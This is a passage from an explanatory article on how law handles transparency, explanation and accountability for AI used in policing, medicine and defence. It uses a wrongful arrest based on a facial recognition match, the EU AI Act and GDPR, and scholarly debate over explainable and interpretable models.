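# Transparency, explanation and accountability in law for AI used in defence, health care and policing

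## What transparency, explanation and accountability mean in law

Police forces, hospitals and armies use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide whom to arrest, whom to treat and what to attack. Many of these decisions carry legal duties. People who build or use an AI system may have to disclose how it works, give reasons for a particular result, or answer in court when the result does harm. Lawyers call these duties transparency, explanation and accountability. They come from bodies of law that developed separately, including the European Union's AI Act and data protection rules, American constitutional law, medical device regulation, the law of criminal evidence and the law of armed conflict.

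AI makes transparency, explanation and accountability harder to achieve because many current systems learn their behaviour from data. No programmer wrote the rule that produced a given result, and even the developers may be unable to explain why the system produced it.

### A match of 93 per cent

In November 2023 a man tried to persuade a girl under twelve to leave a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, with him. Nine months later a sheriff's deputy arrested Robert Dillon for it. Dillon, a commercial crabber, lives in Fort Myers, more than 300 miles away, and says he had never been to Jacksonville Beach. Prosecutors later dropped the charges, and he is suing the city, two officers and the local sheriff. These details are his allegations, not a court's findings, and come from the *First Amended Complaint* (2026) by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group that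 is backing him.

Scott O'Connell, the investigating officer, sent pictures of the suspect to neighbouring forces. Dillon's lawyers believe an officer had taken these by photographing the surveillance footage on a computer screen, with the suspect's face turned aside and partly in shadow. James Walters, a sergeant in the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office, ran them through a facial recognition program. Such a program converts a face into a numerical template, compares it with the templates of stored photographs and returns a list of the closest candidates, each with a similarity score. In his notes, O'Connell recorded the answer he received as "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon. He repeated the phrase when he applied for an arrest warrant, which a judge signed on 1 August 2024.

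A similarity score measures how close two templates are, but it is easy to mistake for the probability that two photographs show the same person. The program can also return lookalikes when the culprit is not in the database, in which case every candidate is wrong. According to the complaint, Walters did not tell O'Connell how many candidates the search had produced, how the others had scored or how poor the image was, and nothing indicates that O'Connell asked.

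O'Connell left several facts out of the application to the judge. Licence-plate readers had not recorded either of Dillon's vehicles in the county around the date, and the restaurant's manager knew the suspect as a regular customer. Dillon had also denied everything by telephone and described a scar running from his hairline to his nose. O'Connell also left out his own department's policy that facial recognition results are "strictly investigative leads". During the call, O'Connell told Dillon that he was looking at a mugshot and surveillance footage and was convinced. The complaint's account of the call contains no mention of facial recognition.

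O'Connell needed to know what the 93 per cent figure measured before he acted on it. The judge needed to know that too, along with the evidence pointing the other way. Dillon needed to know that a program had picked him out, or he could not challenge the identification. Somebody with authority over the sheriff's office needed to know whether its searches were generally reliable. Floridians, whose driving-licence photographs police can search, had an interest in knowing how such searches go wrong. Different people owe these pieces of information, for different reasons, and using one word for all these duties causes much confusion.

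### The terms and how they come apart

Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act*, criticise the Act for using "transparency", "explainability" and "interpretability" interchangeably. Article 13, for instance, requires certain systems to be "sufficiently transparent" for their users to interpret the output, which makes interpretation the measure of transparency. Teodorescu and colleagues predict that this vagueness will create liability risk and deter investment. The prediction is speculative, but the vagueness is evident in the text. They propose defining transparency as both the accessibility and the understandability of a system's workings to people without technical training. Accessibility and understandability are better kept separate, because an organisation can give access to a great deal of information that nobody understands.

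Transparency, in the narrower sense, means making information about an AI system available to someone entitled to it. Publishing the source code of a face-matching program would be a strong form of transparency, but Dillon still could not learn from it why his photograph scored 93. The score depends on numerical settings that the program learned from other faces, and reading them does not reveal which features counted.

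An explanation tells a particular audience why a particular output or decision came out as it did. The definition includes the audience because a table of scores that helps a trained examiner may be useless to a suspect. Outputs and decisions also need different explanations. A program produced the 93, but O'Connell decided to request a warrant. A full explanation of his decision would have to include why he discounted the licence-plate search, which no analysis of the software could show.

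An interpretable model needs no separate explanation because it is simple enough for a person to follow its reasoning directly, as a doctor can with a checklist that adds points for age and blood pressure. For an opaque model, a separate method can produce a post-hoc explanation after the output has appeared. One common form is the counterfactual explanation, which states what would have had to be different for the result to change. For example, it might state that the program would have recommended the transplant if the kidney reading had been better. Even a clear and persuasive post-hoc explanation can lack faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model actually did.

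A system is traceable if records exist from which someone can later reconstruct how it was made and used. It is not transparent if the people who need those records cannot see them. Dillon's complaint shows the effect of lacking access. Many of its central claims (which image Walters submitted, whether his email carried a warning, whether a colleague checked the result) begin "upon information and belief", the phrase American lawyers use for what a plaintiff believes but cannot yet prove. A log of the image, the software version, the candidates and their scores would settle several of those points, even if nobody could explain the score of 93.

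Contestability is an affected person's practical ability to challenge a decision and have it changed. Even an early objection is of little use unless it reaches someone willing or obliged to reconsider the decision. Dillon told O'Connell that he had the wrong man, described his scar and agreed to cooperate with local police, but according to the complaint, O'Connell put none of this in the file.

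### Bovens on accountability

Accountability is the vaguest of the three terms. Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, compared it to "a dustbin filled with good intentions" in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). He defined it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens was writing about the institutions of the European Union, but scholars in many fields have found his definition useful.

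The accountability relation has three stages. First, the actor tells the forum what it did and why. The forum then questions the actor to test both the information and the conduct. Finally, the forum passes judgment. *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, a later scholarly work, divides the relation into much the same stages.

Scholars disagreed about whether the definition of accountability should include sanctions, and some thought reporting and debate were enough. Bovens sided with those who require at least the possibility of sanctions, because that possibility distinguishes being held to account from volunteering information. He counted a wide range of consequences, including a fine, an order to pay damages, a ruined career and a veto over the actor's decision. The forum does not have to impose the consequence itself, so an ombudsman who can only make recommendations still qualifies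 if a parliament may act on them. The forum also does not have to be the actor's superior, since courts and professional bodies often are not.

On this definition, transparency is necessary for accountability but not sufficient, because information released to the public may never reach a forum that will examine it. The same is true of explanation. If the facial recognition program had printed a faultless account of how it arrived at 93, O'Connell could have read it and gone ahead without anyone having to answer for anything.

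The warrant application in Dillon's case had the form of an accountability relation, because O'Connell had to justify himself on oath to a judge who could question him and refuse the warrant. If the complaint is right, it failed at the first stage, because the information was incomplete and the judge could not know that. The lawsuit creates another accountability relation after the event. The defendants are all people or public bodies, and the company that made the software is not among them. The software itself could not be a defendant, because it has no conduct to justify and cannot fear consequences.

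Bovens's definition is deliberately narrow. Another of his papers, *Two Concepts of Accountability*, separates accountability as a mechanism, the relation just described, from accountability as a virtue, a quality for which people praise officials and organisations. Statements of principle that call for "accountable AI" tend to mean the virtue, but a court can enforce only the mechanism. The definition also covers only answering for past conduct, so consulting the public before buying a system is participation in his terms rather than accountability. However, the prospect of having to answer later may well make the buyer more careful.

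### Five audiences

Most legal duties about AI make sense only when one asks who is meant to receive the information.

The professional user is the officer, clinician or soldier who must decide what to do with the system's output. This person needs to know what the output means and when the system fails, early enough to affect the decision. The main danger is automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output when they should question it. Many laws therefore require human oversight, meaning that a person must be able to understand, monitor, override or stop the system. Relying on experts does not remove the problem. According to Dillon's complaint, even professional examiners were wrong about 30 per cent of the time on simulated facial recognition tasks.

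The affected person, the suspect or the patient, needs reasons in terms they can use, mainly to decide whether to challenge the decision and on what grounds. EU law gives some of these people a right to an explanation.

A court tests evidence and assigns responsibility almost entirely on the basis of what the parties present to it. In Dillon's case the judge at least knew about the facial recognition search. ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests* describes the case of Kimberlee Williams, who spent six months in jail. By the ACLU's account, Maryland police had relied on a false match and concealed this from the court when they asked for a warrant.

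A regulator sees many cases, so it can find a pattern of error that no single defendant or patient could see. It can also receive material that nobody would publish, such as trade secrets or police methods. A plain-language summary of one decision would be of little help to a regulator, which needs test results, technical documentation and staff who can understand them.

The public needs to know whether an authority uses a system, under what rules and with what results. At present, people often find out by accident. Dillon's complaint reports fifteen known wrongful arrests in the United States after incorrect facial recognition results. Police arrested Kimberlee Williams in June 2021, but her case did not become public until April 2026.

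### The EU AI Act

The European Union comes closest to having a single code. Its AI Act of 2024 places most duties on two kinds of body, providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its authority for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. The manufacturer of a diagnostic program is a provider, and the hospital that runs it is a deployer. Had Dillon's case happened in Europe, the sheriff's office, which ran the search, would plainly have been a deployer. It is less clear whether the force that sought his arrest would have been one, because it had only read an email.

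The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text, shows how systems are now classified as high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses that put a system in this category; Cobalt, another law firm, gives law enforcement, border control and recruitment as examples. A provider can take its product out of the category by documenting that it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares for an assessment, but not if the system profiles people. Annex I lists EU product-safety laws, including those on medical devices. AI is high-risk under this annex if it is a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of one, and the product must pass an assessment by an outside body before sale. The Act excludes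 AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

The core duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They should have started on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them, according to Cobalt because the technical standards and official guidelines that companies would need were still unfinished. The amended text, as Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces it, gives this timetable:

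| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the original list of banned practices |
| 2 August 2026 | Everything without a date of its own, including the duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that generates intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Core high-risk duties for Annex III systems |
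| 2 August 2028 | Core high-risk duties for AI in products under Annex I |
| 2 August 2030 | Final date for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Under the rule in the last row, a high-risk system already in service when the duties start comes under them only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A police force that buys facial recognition software in 2027 could run it unchanged for almost three years after the Annex III date. A private hospital with an older diagnostic program might never come under the high-risk duties, though medical device law would still bind the manufacturer.

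The Omnibus postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which contain the classification rules, the technical requirements and the duties of providers and deployers. The postponement does not cover the right to an explanation, which is elsewhere in the Act. The Omnibus also requires the European Commission to specify by August 2027 where existing product law for medical devices and some other products already gives equal or better protection. The Commission may then limit the matching requirements of the Act. It could limit the articles on transparency and human oversight, among others, so the content of the 2028 duties for medical AI is not yet settled.

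### The United States

The United States has no equivalent. *Algorithmic Governance for Explainability* (2023) reported that the country had no uniform federal AI law, and Congress has not passed one since. In June 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) described a bipartisan House proposal that would override state AI laws for three years. By late September, *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026) judged that Congress was unlikely to act on any AI issue except electricity costs before the November elections.

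Agencies also regulate their own fields. The Food and Drug Administration treats much medical software as a device, and the Defense Department writes its own rules for weapons. The lowest level of regulation consists of documents like the Jacksonville Beach police order on facial recognition, which forbids officers to act solely on a match. According to Dillon's complaint, the order does not specify what further evidence officers should obtain, how they should judge the quality of an image or what they should disclose to a judge.

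States have kept passing AI laws despite President Trump's warning in December 2025 not to. Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging ahead*, found that they were passing narrower laws, on matters such as chatbots and children, after governors had stopped broader ones. Laws on facial recognition vary widely. According to the complaint, at least twenty jurisdictions, including Boston and Vermont, ban police use. Maine, Maryland, Massachusetts and Montana restrict it, while Detroit and Indiana forbid arrests based only on a match followed by a photo line-up.

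Where no statute applies, people sue under the Constitution. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports a November 2026 ruling in the case of Alain Vizcay Osorio. Police in Kentucky arrested him for cheque fraud, and he later showed that he had not been at the bank. The federal judge, S. Chad Meredith, held that the Constitution forbids an arrest based only on an "uncorroborated conclusion by AI", and refused at this stage to give the detective immunity. The judge saw good reason to think that no warrant would have been issued if the detective had "painted a full picture" of how he identified Osorio. The detective denies wrongdoing, the case has not gone to trial, and the ruling does not bind other courts. Osorio is missing from the list of earlier wrongful arrests in Dillon's complaint, which suggests that the true number is higher than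 fifteen.

Much will depend on what "uncorroborated" means. In Dillon's case, police had the match and also an identification by the restaurant's manager, who picked his photograph out of six. His lawyers reply that her choice only repeated the match. The program had selected Dillon because he looked like the suspect, and officers had chosen the other five faces because they looked like Dillon, so he was almost certain to be the closest likeness to the suspect in the set. The argument is strong, and the Detroit and Indiana rules reflect the same concern. A court that accepted it would have to ask how each piece of evidence was produced, which again depends on records and disclosure.

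### Where explainable AI came from

Lawmakers and vendors often turn to explainable AI (XAI), engineers' own answer to opaque systems. XAI is a research field and a set of methods aimed at making the outputs of AI models understandable to people. *Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions* (2019) notes that researchers were already studying how to explain the earliest AI systems, which reasoned with symbols and logical inference. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) traces the abbreviation to a 2004 paper by van Lent and colleagues, and its popularity to a programme of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research agency.

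DARPA launched the programme in 2016, and the research ran from 2017 to 2021. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *XAI* (2022), the motive was that the coming autonomous systems would be less effective if they could not explain themselves to human users. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017), a briefing by the programme's manager, lists questions users would want to ask, such as "Why did you do that?", "When do you fail?" and "How do I correct an error?". It also names medicine, finance and law as fields of application alongside the military.

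The programme pursued three technical strategies. The first was to alter deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI, so that a network would learn features a person could recognise. The second was to build interpretable models that performed as well as opaque ones. The third, model induction, was to treat the opaque model as a black box and fit a simpler model to its behaviour. This produces a post-hoc explanation, which may not faithfully reflect how the opaque model works.

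In 2021 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US agency, proposed four non-binding principles for explainable AI, which *Algorithmic Governance for Explainability* summarises. A system should give evidence or reasons for its outputs, its users should be able to understand them, the explanation should correctly reflect how the system produced the output, and the system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for or when its confidence level is high enough. A bare "93% match" from a dark photograph of a screen would do badly on most of these principles.

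In DARPA's scheme, the person seeking an explanation is always the user. This suits a soldier working beside a machine and, to a lesser degree, a doctor, but DARPA did not design the programme for a suspect contesting a charge or a court deciding between two parties. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, stated the aim as systems that end users could understand and "appropriately" trust, meaning trust that rises and falls with the system's reliability. This aim proved hard to reach even for users. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021), an account by participants, describes how difficult it was to get people to accept and trust AI, and to find a reasonable way of measuring whether an explanation had helped them.

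## Why opacity is thought to undermine trust and accountability

The case for explainable AI and the case for many of the legal duties rest on much the same argument, which has five steps:

1. High-stakes decisions must be justifiable to the people they affect.
2. Nobody can justify a decision that nobody understands.
3. Nobody understands the output of an opaque model.
4. Explanations restore the missing understanding.
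5. Understanding makes trust and accountability possible.

People often argue that opacity undermines trust and accountability without explaining how. Aula and Erkkilä (2024) observe in *AI and transparency* that calls for transparency often depend on an assumed link between transparency and accountability. The steps in the argument matter because lawmakers who rely on a false one will require the wrong things.

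### The duty to justify a decision

*How is 'transparency' understood by legal scholars and the machine learning community?* (Yeung and Weller, 2018) bases the duty to give reasons on the rule of law. Officials may use public power only with legal authority, and that power can be abused, so somebody must be able to check their decisions. To do so, that person needs to know which factors the official considered, how much weight each one had and how they led to the result. Yeung and Weller add a moral reason that also applies outside government. People want to know why others treated them as they did, in terms they can understand, so that they can judge whether the treatment was right.

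Yeung and Weller hold that an explanation is necessary for legal justification but never sufficient. An officer could explain an arrest fully and truthfully by saying that he disliked the suspect, but that would not justify it. A legal justification also has to show that the officer had authority, followed the required procedure, ignored forbidden factors and reached a result within the bounds of the law.

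How much people want explanations depends on what is at stake. Van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, report on two citizens' juries that met in Manchester and Coventry in 2019. Each jury had 18 members, who heard expert witnesses over five days and then chose between three imaginary systems. One gave full explanations but was less accurate than a human expert, one gave partial explanations and was as accurate as the expert, and one gave no explanations but was more accurate than the expert. The table shows the jurors' choices as percentages of all 36.

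| Scenario | Chose full explanation, lowest accuracy | Chose partial explanation, expert accuracy | Chose no explanation, highest accuracy | Thought an explanation very or fairly important |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke | 0 | 14 | 86 | 28 |
| Kidney transplant | 3 | 6 | 92 | 36 |
| Job recruitment | 19 | 56 | 25 | 67 |
| Criminal justice | 42 | 36 | 22 | 72 |

One juror compared the kidney scenario to a lottery, saying "you just need to know that you won". That comparison fits patients who receive a kidney better than those still waiting. The 36 jurors, most of them recruited through a job website, also do not represent the country. Still, the gap between medicine and criminal justice is large. A plausible reason is that patients and hospitals usually want the same result, so patients benefit from greater accuracy even without an explanation, whereas suspects cannot assume that the police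 are on their side.

The argument applies least well to war, since nobody gives people reasons before attacking them. Any justification has to go to someone else, such as a commander, a court or a parliament.

### London's objection and Alice's chemotherapy

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that doctors can justify using something without understanding how it works. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) sets out his argument to answer it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing its mechanism, and they still do not know for certain why lithium steadies mood, but evidence that the drugs worked was enough to justify prescribing them. London would treat an opaque model the same way, testing it carefully and using it only for the tasks on which it has proved accurate. He calls a blanket preference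 for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless some other benefit makes up for the lost accuracy.

Medical history partly supports him. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations because they believed that removing more tissue would prevent cancer from returning. Clinical trials eventually showed that this explanation was false.

*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the debate, extends the analogy. A clinician can judge how an opaque model was developed and tested much as she would judge a drug trial, and can check whether people of her patient's age or ethnicity were well represented in the training data. This requires transparency about how the developers built the model, but not an explanation of its individual outputs. Da Silva is more cautious and defends unexplainable health AI at least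 for lower-risk uses, if it passes rigorous tests.

The analogy with drugs is limited, however. *Black-box assisted medical decisions* points out that an AI system may recommend a treatment for a condition for which it has not been trialled, because the system can combine scraps of evidence from many sources. A doctor who looked up the treatment's trials would find nothing about her patient's illness. London could answer that researchers should run a trial of the AI system itself, comparing patients whose doctors receive its advice with patients whose doctors do not. But even a well-run trial would mainly show the average effect across patients.

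Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2024), in *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)*, explain why an algorithm's better average results may not be enough. In their example, Alice has advanced cancer and only months to live, but wants to survive until her granddaughter's birth in six months. Her doctor favours chemotherapy, but an algorithm recommends palliative care, and nobody can tell her why. The algorithm aims to maximise quality-adjusted life years, which count a year in poor health as worth less than a healthy one. The doctor follows the algorithm because studies show that its recommendations lead to better results on average than doctors achieve alone.

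Alice cannot tell whether this advice suits her. The algorithm may have predicted that chemotherapy would cause suffering so severe that she would refuse it herself, or that it would not keep her alive for six months. It may also have given no weight to the birth. Muralidharan and colleagues argue that a patient is entitled to see how a decision fits her own values, and that good evidence that the decision is sound is no substitute. They imagine a doctor who has known his patient for thirty years and tells her to trust his choice. Even if he is right and she has every reason to believe him, he has taken a decision that was hers to make.

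This is a good objection to relying on averages, but it counts less against opaque models than it first seems to. Seeing the algorithm's inner workings would not help Alice much, and Muralidharan and colleagues agree that this kind of transparency supplies the wrong sort of information. She needs to know how long she would probably live with chemotherapy and how ill it would make her. An opaque program that estimated both reliably would serve her better than a perfectly clear one that only recommended palliative care. London's argument therefore works well for diagnoses and predictions, but badly for recommendations that decide what a patient should care about.

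Relying on a system's average record also works badly for arrests. The facial recognition program's average record, however good, could not rebut the specific evidence in Robert Dillon's favour, such as his scar and the fact that licence-plate readers had not recorded his vehicles.

### What makes a model opaque

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, distinguishes between black box models that are too complicated for anyone to understand and those that are merely secret. Her main example of a secret model is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use in bail and parole decisions to predict whether someone will be arrested again. According to Rudin, its documentation suggests that people could understand the model if its owner published it. A court that wanted to understand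 COMPAS would need the owner to disclose the model, and explainable AI would add little.

Complicated models are a harder case, but people sometimes exaggerate how little anyone can know about them. Muralidharan and colleagues go too far when they write that it is impossible in principle to determine why a black-box algorithm gave a particular output. Anyone with access to the program can change one entry, run it again and see whether the recommendation changes. Developers can also know what data they used, how often the model errs and in what conditions it fails. They usually lack a true account of the model's reasoning that is short enough for a person to follow.

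Scott O'Connell, the officer who sought Dillon's arrest, did not need that account. He could have learned from a user manual what the score of 93 measured and that dark or angled photographs make errors more likely.

Many newer AI systems write out their reasoning steps in ordinary language before they answer, but this apparent remedy for opacity may not last, according to MGH CLAI's *The AI Black Box*, a page by a medical AI laboratory. On some hard problems, a system cannot reach the answer without writing out its steps. On easier ones, such as spotting an obvious abnormality on an X-ray, it may write them out only from learned habit. That habit could disappear if designers put speed first, or if later systems reasoned in internal states that nobody can read.

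Defenders of opaque models also point out that human minds are opaque. Hatherley and colleagues report that people are often wrong about their own motives and invent reasons afterwards. But a court can cross-examine a witness, compare her answers with other evidence and punish her for lying. The law accepts human reasoning partly because of these checks.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

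Rudin argues that when a hospital or court adds a post-hoc explanation to a complicated model, the explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it matched the model perfectly, it would be a simpler model that did the same job, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90 per cent of cases misdescribes it in the other 10 per cent, and the user may not know which cases those are.

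An explanation can also predict a model's outputs correctly and still misstate how the model reached them. ProPublica, a news organisation, fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a model that uses race can imitate one that uses only age and criminal history. Telling a defendant that he scored badly because he is black might therefore misstate how COMPAS calculated his score, even though it would summarise the pattern of scores fairly accurately.

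Rudin's argument is strongest against explanations meant to imitate a whole model. A counterfactual explanation is a narrower claim, such as that a bank would have granted a loan if the applicant had owed $1,000 less, and anyone with access to the model can check it by running the model again. Rudin objects to counterfactuals partly because the smallest useful change differs from one person to the next, which is a fair criticism of their usefulness but does not make them false.

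Her remedy is to use interpretable models from the start. With data from Broward County, Florida, an algorithm called CORELS produced a complete model for predicting arrest within two years. It predicts an arrest if the person is:

- a man aged 18 to 20;
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences; or
- someone of any age with more than three.

Rudin reports that a short model is as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. If clerks mistyped only 1 per cent of the entries for COMPAS, more than half of the forms would contain a mistake. A judge can also easily see what the short model leaves out. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current charge, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this.

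She suggests banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker rule would only require suppliers to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. It seems better to start with the weaker rule, because it would produce the evidence needed to apply the ban.

The usual reply is that interpretable models are less accurate. DARPA asserted an "inherent tension" between performance and explainability when it announced its programme. Rudin calls the necessary trade-off a myth and notes that DARPA's graph showing it was not based on any data. In her work on electrical failures in New York City, the algorithms she compared differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. The larger gains came from reading the models, finding faults in the data and trying again.

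Rudin's evidence is most convincing for structured data, such as tables with columns for age and number of arrests. She accepts that deep learning brought major gains in image recognition and that interpretability is much harder to define there, but she thinks designers can build some of it in without losing accuracy. Hatherley and colleagues, who are sympathetic to her, report that simplifying models often reduces accuracy. Her argument also predates today's large language models, which have no equally capable interpretable substitute. A court therefore has little excuse for using an opaque reoffending score, while a hospital may have to choose between accuracy and interpretability in software that reads scans.

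London would say that patients are worse off if a model loses accuracy to become easier to understand. Hatherley and colleagues reply that patients benefit only when doctors use a model well. Experts often reject algorithmic advice that they find opaque, so a slightly less accurate model that doctors understand might help more people than a more accurate one that they ignore. The point is sound, but Hatherley and colleagues offer it as a possibility, and only a trial could show whether it holds for a given system.

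The dispute also affects how to read the citizens' juries, because their organisers built the trade-off between accuracy and explainability into the choices. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, a separate study, likewise told participants that more accurate AI is often less explainable. If Rudin is right about structured data, people do not have to choose between the two for some systems.

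### Trust and trustworthiness

DARPA hoped that explanations would produce appropriate trust, but many companies and governments simply want more trust, which the philosopher Onora O'Neill thinks is a foolish aim. *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency* (O'Neill and Bardrick, 2017) gives the example of Bernie Madoff, who cheated hundreds of investors out of billions of dollars and whose victims did not need to trust him more. O'Neill wants "well placed trust and well placed mistrust", which depend on whether somebody is trustworthy in the matter at hand. People can judge this by looking for evidence of honesty, competence and reliability.

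O'Neill was talking about institutions, but her tests also apply to AI with one adjustment. Engineers can measure whether a program is competent and reliable, but the test of honesty applies to the people who sell and use it, who may or may not describe its error rates truthfully. Explanations of single outputs are weak evidence of all three qualities. A fluent explanation may even make people trust a poor result, a risk that researchers have studied in experiments on reliance.

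O'Neill argues that transparency does not solve this either, because it only puts material in the public domain, where people with little time or knowledge often cannot find, understand or assess it. She calls instead for communication, which requires the speaker to care whether the audience has understood.

*Bridging the Transparency Gap* (Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer, 2023) distinguishes accountability from trustworthiness. A trustworthy system gives users good reason to accept its output, while an accountable one lets them place blame properly when the output is wrong. A system could have either quality without the other, since reliability could make it trustworthy even if it kept no records, and excellent records could make even a mediocre system accountable.

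Several critics doubt that understanding alone leads to accountability. *Transparent to whom* argues that nobody can hold an algorithm to account without a critical audience. *Seeing without knowing* argues that being able to see a system is not the same as being able to govern it. Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, argues that both transparency and counterfactual explanations can leave citizens dependent on experts and officials. Metikoš (2025), in *A Procedural Sedative*, worries that organisations will choose explanations that calm people without giving them anything to use in a challenge.

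All four objections fit Bovens's definition of accountability, which requires more than understanding. Understanding a model's inner workings may not always be necessary either. HealthExec, a trade publication, reports an argument by Babic and colleagues that medical AI often combines several components, each a black box, so an investigator would have to piece together a series of partial explanations. They conclude that linking explainability to accountability "may prove to be a red herring". A court can blame a hospital for using an untested program without knowing how the program works, but it would need to know what tests the hospital ran, what warnings the hospital received and who decided to use the program.

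### Kaminski's three reasons for explanation

Some of these disagreements arise because people want explanations for different purposes. In *Binary Governance*, Kaminski (2019) identifies three kinds of concern behind calls to regulate algorithmic decisions: concerns about dignity, concerns about justification, and "instrumental" concerns about preventing harms such as error and bias.

Respect for dignity is one reason to explain a decision to the person it affects. One worry, strongest in Europe, is that letting a machine decide about a human being treats that person as an object. Another is that sorting people into categories fails to treat them as individuals. A third is that secret profiling lets others narrow or manipulate a person's choices. On this view, a patient or suspect may deserve an explanation even if the decision was correct and the explanation will change nothing.

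Justification concerns the legitimacy of the reasoning. Kaminski gives the example of a driver caught speeding on the way to hospital. A human official can see that the reason for the trip matters, but a machine may not have been designed to consider it. The driver therefore needs to know the grounds for the decision so that he can supply the missing fact, and a court or reviewing official needs to know them to judge whether that fact should change the result.

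For correcting errors, explanations are mainly useful to regulators, auditors and developers, who can examine many cases together. They are also of some use to the professional who must catch a mistake before acting on it. Rudin describes a neural network that had learned to use the word "portable" on X-ray images, although the word described the equipment and not the patient's condition. She concedes that even a post-hoc explanation could have exposed the fault. An explanation may help an engineer find a fault even if it is too rough to give a patient as the reason for a diagnosis.

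London and his critics are also partly addressing different concerns. London mainly wants to prevent error, and trials are a good way to do that. Muralidharan and colleagues are defending Alice's right to decide about her own life, which a lower error rate cannot satisfy.

In *Understanding Transparency in Algorithmic Accountability* (2020), Kaminski reports that some critics say individual explanations do not empower people and distract from more effective measures. She thinks the law needs both individual rights and oversight of whole systems, because neither can meet all three concerns alone. She also thinks individual explanations could contribute to oversight. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation leaves much of its oversight to regulators and companies, with little room for outsiders. Journalists and campaigners could collect individual explanations and find a pattern in them,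 although she expects this to be slow and expensive.

### Transparency in law and in computer science

Lawyers and engineers also use the word "transparency" differently. Yeung and Weller explain that in machine learning it increasingly means being able to inspect a system's inner details, for example by reading all its code. In law it covers the people and organisations around the system as well. Gyevnar and colleagues call this difference the "transparency gap". They argue that the law treats transparency as a means to aims such as accountability and human rights, while explainable AI treats it as an end in itself.

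That is a little unfair to XAI, since DARPA's purpose was to help users work with machines. But the difference in scope is real, and the AI Act illustrates it. In the 2021 draft, Gyevnar and colleagues found one set of duties meant to help users, such as instructions that state a system's capabilities and limits, and another meant to show that the provider had complied with the law, including technical documentation and risk management. Tools that explain outputs can meet only a small part of these duties. If such a tool had shown exactly which features of Dillon's face produced the score of 93, it would have achieved what XAI set out to do, but the judge still would not have learned that the restaurant's manager knew the suspect as a regular customer.

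Gyevnar and colleagues warn that lawmakers may adopt engineers' narrow meaning of transparency and leave the wider problems unaddressed, or expect too much of explainable AI and write requirements that no tool can meet. Lawmakers may also give people explanations without any means of acting on them.

The explanation tool may itself legally count as an AI system. Gyevnar and colleagues want assessors to examine the tool and the model together, since a wrong explanation is arguably worse than none. But the draft did not settle whether a provider who improved only the tool would have to get the whole system certified again. If recertification were required, the provider would have a reason to keep an outdated tool.

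## The affected person's right to an explanation

A person in the European Union who wants to know why an automated system turned them down can rely on two laws. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers decisions that a machine effectively makes alone. Article 86 of the AI Act also covers some decisions that people make with a machine's help. Some decisions fall under neither law, possibly including diagnoses that patients receive from an AI medical device.

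### The GDPR's rules on automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. One example in the regulation is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. An organisation may take such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. When the decision rests on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. If the decision uses health or other sensitive data, the organisation needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

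Articles 13 to 15 of the GDPR require the controller to give people "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, and to tell them the significance and expected consequences of those decisions for them. The controller is whoever decides why and how to use personal data. Under Articles 13 and 14, the controller must provide this information without being asked, while Article 15 lets people request it.

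None of these articles mentions a right to an explanation. The phrase "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" appears only in recital 71, part of the regulation's preamble. Recitals help courts interpret EU law but are not binding by themselves.

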